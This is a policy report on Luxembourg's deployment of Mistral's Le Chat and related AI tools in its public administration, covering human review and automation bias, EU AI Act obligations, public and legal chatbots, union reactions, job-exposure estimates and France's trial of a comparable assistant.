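Evidence from the public sector looks more encouraging. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, also from 2023, reports three experiments that Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran in the Netherlands, the last with civil servants. Participants did not follow an algorithm's advice more readily than the same advice from a human expert. However, the civil servants took part shortly after a childcare benefits scandal involving an algorithm, so they may have been unusually wary.

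The two studies also measure different things. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested whether people trust a machine more than a human adviser. An official could trust both equally and still miss their mistakes. Luxembourg most needs to know how many of Le Chat's errors reach a finished document, and the study of consultants comes closer to measuring that.

A more basic problem is that checking takes time. Reading a ten-page file might take 20 minutes, and reading a half-page summary one minute. An official who checks the summary against the whole file saves almost no time. Most people will therefore check only the parts that look odd, but a language model's mistakes often look normal.

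If one summary in fifty contained a serious mistake and staff caught half of these, a unit that handles 40 files a week would pass on a mistake about every two and a half weeks. These rates are invented, but they illustrate how mistakes can still get through regularly despite a low error rate and a human check. Better models would make fewer mistakes, but staff would probably catch a smaller share of them, because someone who has seen 200 good summaries has little reason to open the file for the next one.

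The charter requires human checking but none of the following methods, which can make it work better. Le Chat could link each statement to the passage it came from, so that staff can verify a date in seconds. For important decisions, officials could form their own view before they see the model's answer. Managers could also insert known errors into a sample of documents and measure the share that staff catch. The government needs that figure to decide whether an AI agent may sort mail without someone reading every letter.

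### Duties under the EU AI Act

The AI Act is the EU's main law on AI. It applies directly in Luxembourg and sets stricter rules for riskier uses. The EU amended it through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The dates below reflect the amendment and come mostly from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service last updated in October 2026.

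| Date | What applies | What it means for Luxembourg's tools |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on practices such as social scoring; duty to promote AI literacy | Covers every administration that uses AI |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the remaining rules | Includes rules on disclosing AI-generated content |
| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marking of output from systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 | Probably covers Le Chat; the duty falls on the supplier |
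| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems | Would cover some decisions on public benefits |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products | Little relevance to office tools |

The Act distinguishes between providers, which develop AI systems or put them on the market, and deployers, which use them. For Le Chat, Mistral is presumably the provider and the administrations are deployers. The marking duty applies to providers, as Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains, and requires a signal in the output that software can detect. It does not require a civil servant to write "made with AI" under a note.

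A separate rule on visible labels requires deployers to disclose that AI generated a text if they publish it to inform people about matters of public interest. They are exempt if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. A ministry that follows the charter's rule on checking would usually be exempt. If it published such a text unchecked, it would be legally required to add the label that the charter only recommends.

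Summaries and translations are unlikely to count as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, high-risk uses include some that give people access to essential public services. An agent that assessed whether someone qualified for a benefit could well count as high-risk, even if it ran on the same model as the chatbot.

Houtsch gave RTL Lëtzebuerg the example of a citizen who sends a document by email or through MyGuichet, the state's online portal. AI puts the document in the right category and checks whether it is complete. The Act exempts narrow procedural tasks, and its preamble lists sorting incoming documents as an example, but it is less clear whether the exemption covers the completeness check. If the system wrongly marked a benefit application as incomplete and nobody looked at it again, the applicant could wait weeks for money they were entitled to.

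Under the Act, an organisation that gives a general system a high-risk purpose can become a provider, with much heavier duties. An official who built an agent to rank applications for housing aid could therefore unintentionally bring those duties on the whole ministry. The charter does not cover this, and the ministry would do well to add a rule about it before December 2027.

For high-risk systems, the AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement and covers it in more detail than the charter does. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Providers must design the system so that these people can stay aware of automation bias, a term the Act itself uses.

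The government's bill to apply the Act, submitted in December 2024, would make Luxembourg's data protection authority, the CNPD, the single point of contact and the coordinator of several supervisory authorities, according to *Réponse commune à la question parlementaire N° 2423* (Margue, Obertin and Delles, July 2025). The CNPD would also watch over fundamental rights in the use of AI, and organisations could challenge its decisions before the administrative court. The CNPD already enforces the GDPR, so it can examine how Le Chat handles personal data whether or not the bill passes.

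### Training

The Act also requires providers and deployers of AI to help their staff understand it. According to AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026), the 2026 amendment means they no longer have to guarantee that each person reaches a certain level of AI literacy. Offering good courses may therefore be enough, even if many users do not attend them.

Luxembourg's GovCampus offers at least two courses on Mistral's tools, both free for public employees. The four-hour *Introduction to Mistral AI* includes exercises with Le Chat and teaches participants how the choice of hosting affects where their data goes, which is the idea behind the charter's table. The seven-hour *AI basics & real-world use cases for MISTRAL AI* is mostly about productivity: writing requests, summarising long texts and automating routine work. It also aims to teach participants to recognise the limits of AI and correct common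 errors.

Participants need a Le Chat account and can ask the "AI Champion" in their ministry or administration about getting one. A named colleague to ask could be as useful as a course, particularly for questions such as whether staff may put a certain file into Copilot.

Both courses are in English, which is not one of the administration's three working languages. They are aimed at interested staff, so they may miss the people most likely to trust an answer without checking it. Neither course description mentions the charter or automation bias. The ministry has promised further training through the national institute of public administration and GovTech Lab to promote the charter's rules. If Dell'Acqua's results apply here, those sessions should let staff practise finding mistakes in a convincing summary, because learning to write better requests did not protect the consultants.

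## What has been put into use for staff and for citizens

By summer 2026, more than 14,000 public employees had access to the state's AI, and a chatbot for the public was ready for Guichet.lu, the state's information site on administrative procedures. In June, the use of AI within the procedures themselves was still only planned. The campaign's website describes the legal chatbot as in development.

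The staff figure comes from the Luxembourg government's *Manner sichen, einfach froen!* ("Search less, just ask!", 2026), the slides from a press conference on 6 July. Guichet.lu's undated notice *New feature* announces that the public chatbot is live. The first four promises below come from the launch statement of 4 March, and the fifth from the campaign's page on Le Chat.

| Promise | Promised date | Latest evidence | Status |
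|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot for all civil servants | "In the coming weeks" | More than 14,000 people with access since mid-June 2026 | In service, but probably not for everyone |
| Agents that staff design themselves | Same as the chatbot | Two agent services in the AI charter's table | Listed for staff; extent of use unknown |
| A legal chatbot on Legilux | None | Campaign page lists it as an objective | In development |
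| Chatbots on the most visited government websites | None | Chatbot live on Guichet.lu | Delivered on one site |
| AI inside administrations' own programs | None ("next phase") | CTIE director described it as the next step in June 2026 | Planned |

### Who has the staff chatbot

Wider access, expected in the "coming weeks", came after about fifteen weeks. The number of people with access then rose from the 700 reported at the launch to 14,000.

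The 14,000 users equal about 36% of the state's employees and slightly outnumber the 13,122 employees in general administration, which suggests that the government started with office staff and left out most teachers. But the figure may include people outside the central state, and more may have joined since July. The reported €8 million a year comes to about €570 per user.

Many people with access may never open their account. Neither the campaign's page on Le Chat nor the AI charter gives the number of active users. The CTIE runs the software, so it could probably count its weekly users and how many people come back after the first month.

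The slides call the staff tool a "sovereign AI agent", which probably means Le Chat. There is less evidence about agents in the stricter sense. The Luxembourg Ministry for Digitalisation lists two agent services in its charter but gives no examples of agents that civil servants have built. A count of agents "in use" would not show how much staff use them, because it would include both an agent that one person tried once and one that sorts a unit's mail every morning.

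### From the chatbot to the incoming mail

On 25 June 2026 the government held eGovDay, a conference on digital administration, with AI as the main theme. RTL Lëtzebuerg reported that the new tools were available to state employees after a test phase. Houtsch, the CTIE's director, said the next step was to build AI gradually into administrative processes, in addition to the chatbot that employees use themselves.

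Houtsch gave the example of a document that a citizen sends by email or through MyGuichet. He said AI could take over the work of sorting it and checking that it is complete from an official, but only once the state had integrated the AI into the process.

Suppose a resident applies for a housing grant and sends scans of a payslip, a lease and a bank statement. The software turns the scans into text, and the model classifies each document. It then marks each document the grant requires as present or missing. An official receives the sorted file, corrects any mistakes and decides on the grant.

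The sorting will probably help more with email than with MyGuichet. Someone who applies through the portal has already chosen a procedure and often uploads each document to a labelled field, so the software already has most of the information it needs. Someone who sends an email may attach documents without saying which procedure they are for.

Checking completeness is harder, because a submitted document can still be useless. A payslip might be for the wrong month, or a lease might lack its signature page. Ordinary software can check that a file exists, but a model has to read it to find these problems.

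The AI can miss a gap in an application or report one that does not exist. Suppose 200 of 1,000 applications a month are incomplete. If the AI spots 95% of the incomplete ones and wrongly flags 3% of the others, it flags 190 files correctly and 24 incorrectly. Software that wrote to applicants automatically would ask 24 people for documents they had already sent. An official who checked the 214 flagged files first could stop those letters without checking all 1,000 applications. The official who decides on the applications would still have a good chance of noticing the gaps in the ten incomplete files that the AI missed.

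These rates are invented, but they show that a human check can take fairly little work if it comes at the right point. It also needs to come before the letter goes out, not only before the final decision.

An existing project at the maritime affairs office aims to remove more of the checking. According to the Ministry for Digitalisation, the office wants a tool called AI Reader to extract data from visas and other official documents "without human intervention" and feed it into the office's systems. This may be compatible with the rule that a member of staff must check decisions about people, since copying a passport number is not such a decision. But a wrong digit could still cause trouble for a sailor later, and the official who makes a decision using that number may have no reason to doubt it.

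### The chatbot on Guichet.lu

The Guichet.lu chatbot answers general questions about administrative procedures. The Luxembourg government presented it as the logical next step after the staff tool and wants it to offer help around the clock. The site's helpdesk had received 42,600 requests in 2026, or about 1,600 a week if the count runs to the early July press conference.

According to Guichet.lu, people can use the chatbot in German, English and French, and in most other European languages through machine translation. It understands questions in Luxembourgish, the national language, but for now answers them in French. Luxembourgish is the only one of the three administrative languages that the chatbot does not answer in. The 1984 language law requires offices to answer letters written in Luxembourgish in the same language "as far as possible", though this duty may not extend to a chatbot.

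Each answer goes through about 15 seconds of moderation before the user sees it. Guichet.lu does not explain how this works, but at that speed the moderator is almost certainly another program, which might compare the draft with the site's pages or block unsuitable content. Most chatbots start replying within a second or two, so the state seems to have accepted a slower service in exchange for an extra check.

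The chatbot does not provide information on a person's own applications, declarations or cases. This reduces the privacy risk but limits how much work the chatbot can take from the helpdesk. Someone who wants to know why a payment is late still has to contact a person.

Guichet.lu also states that only information on Legilux is legally binding. A person who misses a deadline because of a wrong answer may therefore have little legal recourse, even though the answer came from an official website.

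The notice does not name the company behind the model. The launch statement described the website chatbots as projects with local partners, so the Guichet.lu chatbot may not be a product of the Mistral partnership.

### Where the legal chatbot comes from

Preparations for the legal chatbot began well before the state signed with Mistral. In a written answer to member of parliament Alex Donnersbach, justice minister Margue (2025) traced them to 2017, when the state rebuilt its official journal and put the data into a standard structure that software can process.

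The Central Legislative Service, which runs Legilux, later proposed using AI to label legal documents by content. The aim was to connect a chatbot to a "knowledge graph", a database of how Luxembourg's legal texts relate to each other. The Ministry for Digitalisation lists this project under funding calls that it replaced in 2024, so the chatbot idea probably also predates the 2025 AI strategy.

The Government of Luxembourg made the project a flagship of that strategy under the name 4LM, short for Luxembourg Legal Large Language Model. The March 2026 launch statement then presented the Legilux chatbot as part of the collaboration with Mistral.

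The state could deliver a legal chatbot without a specialised model. A general model that retrieves passages from Legilux would be cheaper to build and easier to keep current, because adding a law to a database takes minutes, much less time than retraining a model. A specialised model might handle Luxembourg's legal terms better, but it is unclear from the campaign's page on 4LM whether anyone is training one.

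### How a legal chatbot answers, and how it goes wrong

With retrieval, developers cut the legislation into short passages, often one article each, and label each passage with its law, number and date. A program converts every passage into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, so passages on similar subjects get similar lists. It converts the user's question in the same way and picks the passages whose lists are closest to the question's. The language model receives these passages with the question and an instruction to answer only from them.

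Luxembourg used this approach in 2023, when the National Library opened a chatbot for its digitised historical newspapers, according to the Luxembourg government's *Eluxemburgensia.lu now has a new chatbot* (2023). The library's experts indexed the documents so that the chatbot would base its answers on press articles, and they used technology from OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT. Wrong answers about people's rights can do more harm than wrong answers about a nineteenth-century election, because they can cost people money.

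If a tenant asks how many months' rent a landlord may demand as a deposit, the search might return an article on business premises because its wording is closer to the question. The model would then summarise the wrong rule clearly and faithfully. The same thing can happen when an exception is in a different article from the main rule, as is common in legislation.

The search might also return an outdated version of the right law. For example, if the original law allowed a deposit of three months' rent and a later act reduced this to two, the later act may only replace the word "three" with "two" in a certain article. A search about rent or deposits can easily miss that act because it contains neither word.

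Consolidation solves this problem by merging a law and its amendments into one current text. But Margue told parliament that 969 laws in force still needed consolidating on Legilux, and that the government had set no detailed timetable. The Central Legislative Service published 422 consolidations of laws in the 25 months to the end of October 2025, about 17 a month. At that pace, 969 laws would take almost five years. The work could take longer, because each new amendment requires another consolidation and the 422 probably include several versions of the same laws.

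The backlog may matter less for everyday questions than one would expect from its size, since the service gives priority to texts of particular interest and often updated those on Covid within hours. But it dealt first with most of the texts that three or fewer acts had amended, so the remaining laws probably include many that have been amended repeatedly, where the original text is most misleading. The service knows which laws these are, so it could make the chatbot warn users or decline to answer when it relies on one of them.

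Translation adds another risk, because legislation is in French and the campaign promises answers in other languages. The French word *caution*, for example, can mean a deposit or a person who guarantees someone else's debt. A chatbot answering in English could pick the wrong meaning, and people who rely on the translation because they don't read French well would have difficulty checking it.

Finally, the model may invent a rule. If the search returns nothing useful, the model should reply that it has no answer, but it may instead draw on its training data, which probably contains far more French law than Luxembourg law. It could then give the tenant the French limit, which would look plausible because the two legal systems have much in common.

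Small error rates at each step add up. If the search finds the right passage 95% of the time, the text is current 97% of the time and the model explains it correctly 97% of the time, only about 89% of answers will be right, assuming the errors are independent. In this example, which again uses invented rates, a developer who measured only the last step would report a 3% error rate when about 11% of answers were wrong.

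The reminder on Guichet.lu that only Legilux is binding would also be less effective on Legilux itself, because the chatbot's explanation would appear on the same website as the binding text. The design would have to make the difference between the two very obvious.

### What an error rate would have to measure

Guichet.lu published no error rate with its launch notice, and the campaign's page on 4LM sets no accuracy target for the legal chatbot. The state could measure the accuracy of both tools without much difficulty, because the helpdesk already has thousands of real questions.

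A reasonable test would be to put 500 of these questions, chosen at random, to the chatbot and have two specialists mark each answer independently. If 50 answers were wrong, the estimated error rate would be 10%, plus or minus roughly 2.6 percentage points. With only 100 questions, the margin would be about 6 points, too wide to show whether a new version was better. The state would need a sample of similar size for each language it wanted to compare, including Luxembourgish and at least one language that relies on machine translation.

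The specialists should count refusals separately, since a chatbot that declines half of all questions can have a very low error rate and still be useless. They should also distinguish errors such as a wrong telephone number from errors such as a wrong deadline. Helpdesk staff make mistakes too, so their answers to the same questions would give a fair comparison.

If the chatbot handled half as many questions as the helpdesk received in the first part of 2026, even a 5% error rate would mean wrong information for more than 1,000 people in about six months. Most of these errors may go unnoticed, because people who believe a wrong answer have no reason to complain.

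### The twelve AI4LUX projects

The AI4Lux website's sitemap has twelve project headings: training, cybersecurity, skills and the labour market, legal text, climate, health, public service, cultural heritage, education, energy, space, and the financial sector. Mistral has a visible role in only two. The public service project is Le Chat, and the launch statement links the legal chatbot to the company. The other ten project pages do not name Mistral, although the Government of Luxembourg presents the partnership on the home page as the way to implement the projects.

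Some of the ten already offer something people can use. AI4Lux's *Skills for tomorrow* points citizens to a free introductory course on AI, schools to guidance on using AI in lessons, and employees to practical training. In finance, a centre with eight spaces for trying out AI opened on 13 April 2026, according to AI4Lux's *The AI Experience Centre at the LHoFT*.

The education ministry is running an awareness campaign that warns young people against treating chatbots as friends. Its mascot is René, a mannequin with a tablet for a head. In a larger project, the ministry plans to turn the school curriculum into a digital platform on national infrastructure, with AI assistants that help teachers plan lessons and write exercises. That project has not yet reached its pilot phases, according to AI4Lux's *AI in education*.

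Several other projects are programmes for the rest of the decade:

- AI4Lux's *Near‑Real‑Time Energy System Operation* describes work until 2030 on managing electricity, gas, heat and hydrogen together.
- Small companies should get open data and AI tools against cyberattacks between 2026 and 2030, under AI4Lux's *Luxembourg Cybersecurity Factory*.
- The climate project, in AI4Lux's *Climate Service Center (CSC)*, is a detailed computer model of the region that should move from prototype to full operation from 2026 onward.
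- AI4Lux's *AI for Space Sustainability* covers tracking objects in orbit and avoiding collisions.

Mistral's absence from these four is unsurprising, because balancing a power grid or predicting a satellite's path mostly requires kinds of AI other than the language models Mistral sells.

Language models would be more useful in the remaining three. AI4Lux's *AI in Health* includes software that writes up doctors' paperwork and a long-term plan to tailor treatment to a patient's genes. The labour ministry is improving its data on jobs and skills and wants to add chatbots for citizens later, according to AI4Lux's *AI‑Powered Skills Insights*. AI4Lux's *A Strategic Framework for Culture and AI in Luxembourg* promises easier access to the country's collections, but the project is still bringing institutions and artists together. Mistral's models could be used in any of these three.

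### The algorithm register

The public register of AI uses in Luxembourg's administrations was online by 7 December 2026, according to Le Quotidien, which did not report how many entries it had. In June, Tageblatt quoted Obertin as promising that people would see "quite precisely" where the state uses AI and for what. Obertin was probably referring to the register.

To meet that standard, an entry would have to name the tool and the ministry that uses it, and also explain what the tool does, whose data it processes and whether an official checks the result.

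A list of 27 projects that the Ministry for Digitalisation has funded gives some idea of what a complete register would include. The list is not exhaustive, and a few of the projects, such as a policy for preserving digital archives, are not AI systems. Many of the projects carry little risk for the public. For example, one recognises politicians in the government's press photos, another finds new buildings in aerial images, and a third looks for leaks in the water network of 29 municipalities.

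Others bear much more directly on decisions about people. The state's human resources centre wants AI to help check whether applicants are eligible to take the civil service aptitude test. ADEM, the employment agency, plans a tool to help its staff assess which jobseekers need which support. JUAIDE would suggest relevant laws and court decisions to judges while they draft a judgment. Details in the register would matter most for these entries, because a person who is turned down for a test or a training course may not know that software played a part.

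The state may also be using AI to draft more of its letters. ADEM wants its staff to use a system that writes personalised replies to jobseekers. The data protection authority, the CNPD, plans to use a language model to find information and draft its answers to the public. The ministry mostly does not say whether these tools are in service yet, so the list cannot replace the register.

### Parliamentary question 4435

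On 10 July 2026, members of parliament Ben Streff and Ben Polidori asked the prime minister and the ministers for the civil service, culture, and media about the use of generative AI in ministries' communication. Civil service minister Wilmes (2026) replied on 17 July that the question was outside his remit. On 20 July, Frieden (2026) wrote that it also concerned the economy ministry.

These letters deal only with who should reply. A full answer would show whether ministries follow the AI charter's advice to label content for the public when AI has written all of it. It could also cover material that a register of AI systems might miss, since a single entry for Le Chat would not show which press releases or social media posts it wrote.

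## What civil servants and their representatives say

Luxembourg's civil service organisations welcome AI as a tool to help civil servants with their work, provided that people still make the decisions. Most of their public statements predate the general release of Le Chat, and the government does not seem to have published a survey of Le Chat's users. The closest substitute is France's trial of Assistant IA, in which most testers found the tool useful but more than half thought other AI tools met their needs better.

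### The round table and question 3806

The government held its round table on AI, the "KI-Dësch" (AI table), at Senningen Castle on 12 March 2026, according to Chronicle.lu (2026). Employees' representatives could still influence how the state used the chatbot, but the decision to buy it had been made long before.

The Luxembourg Ministry of State's *Trilateral Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists eight members of the government who attended the roundtable. The ministers for finance, health and education are among them, but Serge Wilmes, the civil service minister, is not, even though civil servants were one of the three groups invited. The ministry does not name the organisations that spoke for civil servants.

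The participants agreed that Luxembourg needs a comprehensive study of AI's effects on productivity, the labour market, training and education. They also wanted much better data, ideally in real time. The ministry gave no deadline for the study and did not say who would carry it out.

A week later, two members of parliament from the DP, one of the governing parties, asked how the government had prepared the talks. Bauler and Graas (2026) wanted to know whether it had first consulted the civil servants' chamber, the state employees' union CGFP and its municipal partner, the FGFC. They asked the government to say either what worries these organisations had raised about the organisation of work, skills and the protection of staff, or why it had not consulted them.

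This question, number 3806, went to Wilmes and to the interior minister, Léon Gloden. On 15 April, Gloden wrote that it also concerned the prime minister (Gloden, 2026, *Question parlementaire n° 3806 du 19 mars 2026*). The government does not appear to have published an answer to the question itself, so it is still unclear whether the unions had a say before the announcement.

French unions have complained about a similar order of events. On 16 June 2026 the French government presented its AI plan for public services and started extending several tools to all state staff. Negotiations with the unions opened two days later. In its opening statement for that meeting, *Déclaration liminaire* (2026), the CGT objected that a government cannot roll out tools first, train staff later, negotiate after that and call the result social dialogue.

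The French unions, however, have a formal negotiation. Its aim is a framework agreement on AI across the whole civil service, according to *Déploiement et utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle dans la fonction publique* (2026), a notice from the DGAFP, the state's personnel directorate. Luxembourg's round table led only to agreement that a study was needed.

### What the civil service's own organisations want

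The CGFP is the umbrella union for public employees. At its annual conference in December 2025, its president, Romain Wolff, told about 400 delegates that the union was not hesitant about AI and that the technology could make the administration more efficient and improve its services. His condition was that a person must always make the final decision and take responsibility for it.

The January 2026 issue of *fonction publique*, the magazine of the CGFP union, opens with an editorial by the union's general secretary, Steve Heiliger. He begins with New Year's wishes, then reveals that an AI wrote them. He argues that the public service cannot shut itself off from AI, but that modernisation must relieve staff and never replace them.

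At a conference on 15 January, Marilène Marques of the union's executive committee said that staff starting to use AI worry about how to use it, when they are allowed to, and which personal data they may enter. Marques asked for clear legal rules and reliable internal ones. The AI charter now specifies which personal data staff may enter, at least for the six services in its table.

Mona Guirsch, president of the chamber that represents public employees, made the most specific demands. She wants unions and staff representatives to take part in decisions early, and a legal ban on measuring typing speed or counting keystrokes. She opposes using AI to assess people or dismiss them because they adapt too slowly. She also suggested bonuses for staff who improve their digital skills.

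Guirsch did not mention Le Chat, but her concern about hidden monitoring is relevant to it. The CTIE could probably record how often each person uses it. A manager with access to these records might treat 50 requests a day as a sign of hard work, or of laziness. The EU's AI Act classes AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers as high-risk but does not generally ban them, so Guirsch is asking for more protection than the Act provides.

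Wilmes told the same conference that about 2,000 state employees, roughly 5% of the workforce, had attended training in the previous year. Claude Wiseler, the president of parliament, warned against letting software influence personnel decisions. Suppliers had offered parliament such software, and he called using it a dangerous step because people would be giving up responsibility. His warning could also apply to the state's plan to have AI help check who may sit the civil service aptitude test.

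### The OGBL and the LCGB

The OGBL, the country's largest union, has been more combative when politicians have linked AI to staff numbers. In December 2025 a local politician from the CSV, Frieden's party, told the Dudelange municipal council that rising personnel costs were a worry and that AI could help optimise staffing. *In Luxembourg, a dispute has erupted over digitalisation at the municipal level* (Mort, 2025) reports that the OGBL called this unacceptable. The union pointed out that the CSV's own programme presents AI as a way to make administration more efficient, without proposing staff cuts.

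The OGBL's finance branch sounds much more optimistic. In its *Secteur Financier Newsletter* (2026), the branch expects AI to create more new occupations than it removes. The English edition urges companies and employees to see AI "not as a threat, but as a strategic ally", which is close to Mensch's view. The branch was writing about bank employees, so its optimism is weak evidence of what the union thinks about AI in town halls or ministries.

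In June 2026, the OGBL published a joint position with the LCGB, another large union (OGBL, 2026). It lists AI and automation among the major changes facing the country, alongside energy prices and housing. The two unions want the country to compete through investment rather than through lower wages or weaker social protection.

The LCGB had published 12 demands on AI two years earlier. Its brochure (LCGB, 2024) covers risk assessments in companies, information cards for AI systems, employees' right to participate, and training. The union also proposes funding social insurance from a wider range of sources, presumably because contributions depend on wages and would fall if AI replaced workers.

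These positions show what the organisations will accept, but they provide no evidence of whether Le Chat has made anyone's work easier or harder.

### Would the tools replace staff?

Obertin has promised that the tools are not meant to replace staff. All Eyes On Me quoted Mensch as calling AI "an opportunity rather than a threat" because it leaves people more time for creative tasks. Both have an interest in reassuring staff, since employees will make little use of a chatbot they fear.

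Wolff accepts part of this argument. He expects AI to create some jobs and eliminate others, but he doubts that the people who lose their jobs will get the new ones. A clerk who mainly sorted mail may not be able to move into a job supervising the software that sorts it.

The CGFP presents Obertin as agreeing with it, but her promise leaves room for disagreement. Even if nobody loses a job to the software, the state could have fewer posts in ten years if it does not replace people who retire. Obertin's statement does not rule this out, because it includes no commitment on the number of posts.

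The promise could eventually become harder to keep if spending on AI rises. An employer who paid Mensch's estimate of €10,000 per employee per year for heavy use of AI would need either considerably more work from each person or a smaller payroll. Luxembourg's reported payments to Mistral come to only about €570 per user per year, so the cost of the chatbot creates little such pressure so far.

In a 2026 presentation, STATEC, Luxembourg's statistics office, argued that higher productivity than in partner countries would raise employment in the long run. Historically, higher productivity has led to higher wages, which have attracted workers from abroad. The argument applies to the economy as a whole, but the number of posts in a ministry depends more on budgets and political choices.

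Luxtoday's *Will artificial intelligence replace your job?* (2026) reports a survey by the recruitment site Moovijob in which 46% of workers in Luxembourg feared losing their job to automation. That is several times any main study's estimate of the share of jobs at risk.

### Where the 72% figure comes from

All Eyes On Me also reported that AI could transform up to 72% of jobs in Luxembourg, but gave its source only as "estimates". The figure almost certainly comes from Implement Consulting Group's *The economic opportunity of AI in Luxembourg* (2024), which Google commissioned. It estimates that people in 72% of the country's 515,000 jobs will work with generative AI. AI would partly or fully displace another 6%, about 31,000 jobs, and would not automate the remaining 22%.

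"Transformed" describes the 72% loosely. The consultants counted only jobs in which AI assists a person and excluded those it might take over. Including both groups would raise the figure to 78%.

According to Delano's *A skills plan to limit AI-related job losses* (2025), Georges Mischo, then labour minister, cited the same study's 6% figure in a parliamentary reply and concluded that the overall effect on the labour market was likely to be positive.

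Two later studies, STATEC's *Impact de l'IA sur le marché du travail luxembourgeois* (2025) and Implement Consulting Group's *The AI opportunity for eGovernment in Luxembourg* (2025), estimate that a larger share of jobs is at risk. The second covers only public administration, and Google commissioned it too.

| Study | Jobs covered | AI assists | AI could take over | Little or uncertain effect |
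|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Implement Consulting Group, 2024 | All | 72% | 6% | 22% |
| STATEC, 2025 | All | 55% | 14% | about 31% |
| Implement Consulting Group, 2025 | Public administration | 66% | 14% | 21% |

STATEC's 14% is about 64,000 jobs. The consultants' 14% is about 4,500 public administration jobs in which AI would automate more than half of the tasks, but they expect "some job transitions" rather than mass dismissals.

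All three estimates come from models. The researchers took lists of the tasks in each occupation, judged which tasks AI could do, and counted how many people in Luxembourg have those occupations. The lists come from O*NET, an American database, so they may be a poor description of the work of a Luxembourg official who uses three languages. STATEC acknowledges that its method does not account for jobs that do not exist yet or for differences between sectors.

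The studies' results also depend heavily on judgement. STATEC considers 56% of administrative support jobs automatable, while Implement Consulting Group lists general office clerks among the workers AI will only assist. Civil servants in these jobs are among those whose work the government most wants to speed up.

STATEC finds public administration particularly exposed to AI, but thinks the state is unlikely to replace its staff soon because it faces less competition than companies do. That is a reasonable guess, but it is less reassuring if budgets tighten, as the argument in Dudelange showed.

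STATEC puts 18% of women's jobs in the automatable group, compared with 11% of men's, mainly because more women work in administrative support and sales. Women hold 53.4% of state jobs, according to Wilmes. Cuts to clerical posts would therefore probably affect women most, although many women who work for the state are teachers.

### How France tested its assistant

France's trial gives a better idea of what office staff think of such a tool after using it. The DITP, the French state's reform office, worked with researchers from several public laboratories and presented the results in *Expérimentation de l'Assistant IA dans la fonction publique* (2026).

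The office ran questionnaires in the economic and finance ministries and also sent two to testers in the justice ministry, where 700 people answered the one on their experience. Its three focus groups included two short timed tasks. According to *L'État a choisi une IA répondant mal aux besoins des agents* (Carbon, 2026), the trial covered six ministries or groups of ministries, so the questionnaires did not cover most of them.

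The DITP does not name the model. The French economy ministry's 2025 agreement provided for Mistral Medium V3 or a later version, and *ChatGPT interdit aux fonctionnaires* (Imperatrice, 2026) also mentions a French model in connection with the national rollout. The testers therefore probably used a Mistral model, but the version is unknown and may have changed during the trial.

This makes the trial more relevant to Luxembourg than a test of Microsoft's Copilot would be. But Luxembourg could be running a newer or older model, and the software around a model also affects how useful people find it.

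### What the testers thought

The main results are below. The finance ministries' final questionnaire, in June 2026, drew 465 replies.

| Answer | Share | Who answered |
|---|---:|---|
| The assistant is useful for my job | 75% | Finance and justice testers |
| I would recommend it to a colleague | 65% | Finance and justice testers |
| Other generative AI tools meet my needs better | 57% | Probably the same group |
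| I use non-sovereign tools less at work because of it | 56% | Finance and justice testers |
| It saves me time | 66% | Not specified |
| Risk: possible errors | 76% | Finance testers, June |
| Risk: leaks of sensitive or confidential data | 60% | Finance testers, June |
| Risk: environmental impact | 53% | Finance testers, June |
| Risk: loss of knowledge or skills | 46% | Finance testers, June |
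| Risk: fewer jobs | 25% | Finance testers, June |

The charts show a seven-point scale for usefulness, recommendation and use of other tools, so the first four questions probably all used one. The 75% who found the assistant useful seem to include people who only "rather" agreed. That is a good result, but weaker than if three quarters had been enthusiastic.

Of the 66% who reported saving time, about half put the saving at less than one hour a week, and 4% put it at several hours a day. So only about a third of all respondents thought they saved several hours a week or more. One manager reported saving no time in general, because everything still needed the manager's approval.

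Of the uses the DITP classified, 71% were requests for the assistant to produce something, such as a draft, a summary or a translation, and 28% were requests for information or advice. These uses resemble the everyday work that Luxembourg wants Le Chat to support, so the French opinions are more relevant to the chatbot than to agents that sort mail.

Most testers found the assistant useful, but most also preferred other tools. One tester said ChatGPT was ahead because its answers were more complete and better structured, while the assistant's were sometimes rather short.

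Carbon, writing in the free-market journal *Contrepoints*, pointed out that the government's press kit included the 75%, 65% and 56% figures but left out the 57%. The omission made the trial look more successful than it was. But Carbon overstated the finding by applying the 57% to all state employees, when it covers only the testers who answered. He also argued for abolishing administrative tasks and shrinking the state, which the survey neither supports nor contradicts.

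For Luxembourg, the most encouraging result is that 56% said they used tools such as ChatGPT less, even though a similar share thought other tools were better. A convenient official chatbot can apparently keep some work inside the state's systems without being the best on the market. However, people may have exaggerated this change because they were telling their employer that they had moved to the approved tool.

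Lack of trust in the answers was the most common obstacle to using the assistant, followed by not knowing which functions suited the job. But fewer than 200 of the 1,139 respondents named even the most common obstacle, judging by the chart, and 155 reported none. Some testers complained that they could not enter sensitive data. Luxembourg has removed that obstacle for Le Chat when web search is off.

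### The risks they named

Errors were the most common concern by a wide margin, which fits the lack of trust. The testers were not asked how many errors they had found, so the 76% is the share who were concerned about errors, not the rate at which errors occurred. An official who has never noticed a mistake might still choose this answer.

The 60% who said they worried about data leaks were judging a French system that is hosted differently from Luxembourg's. On-site hosting at the CTIE might reduce this worry if staff trust the CTIE.

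The DITP lists 13 "debts", meaning problems that build up after the first gain in productivity. One is the gradual loss of judgement when people leave the reasoning to AI, which may be hard to notice. Another is the work of checking and correcting AI output. A third is a denser working day, when managers respond to saved time by expecting more from staff. The researchers warn that these problems could occur, but the trial was too short to show whether they do.

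Only a quarter of respondents named job cuts, but very few respondents held the jobs most at risk. In the evaluation's sample, 86% were in category A, the senior grade of the French civil service, and only 3% were in category C, which includes most clerical staff. STATEC estimates that AI could automate fewer than 2% of managerial and professional jobs, compared with 56% of administrative support jobs. A survey of clerks might well have found much more concern about job cuts.

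### Who answered, and who didn't

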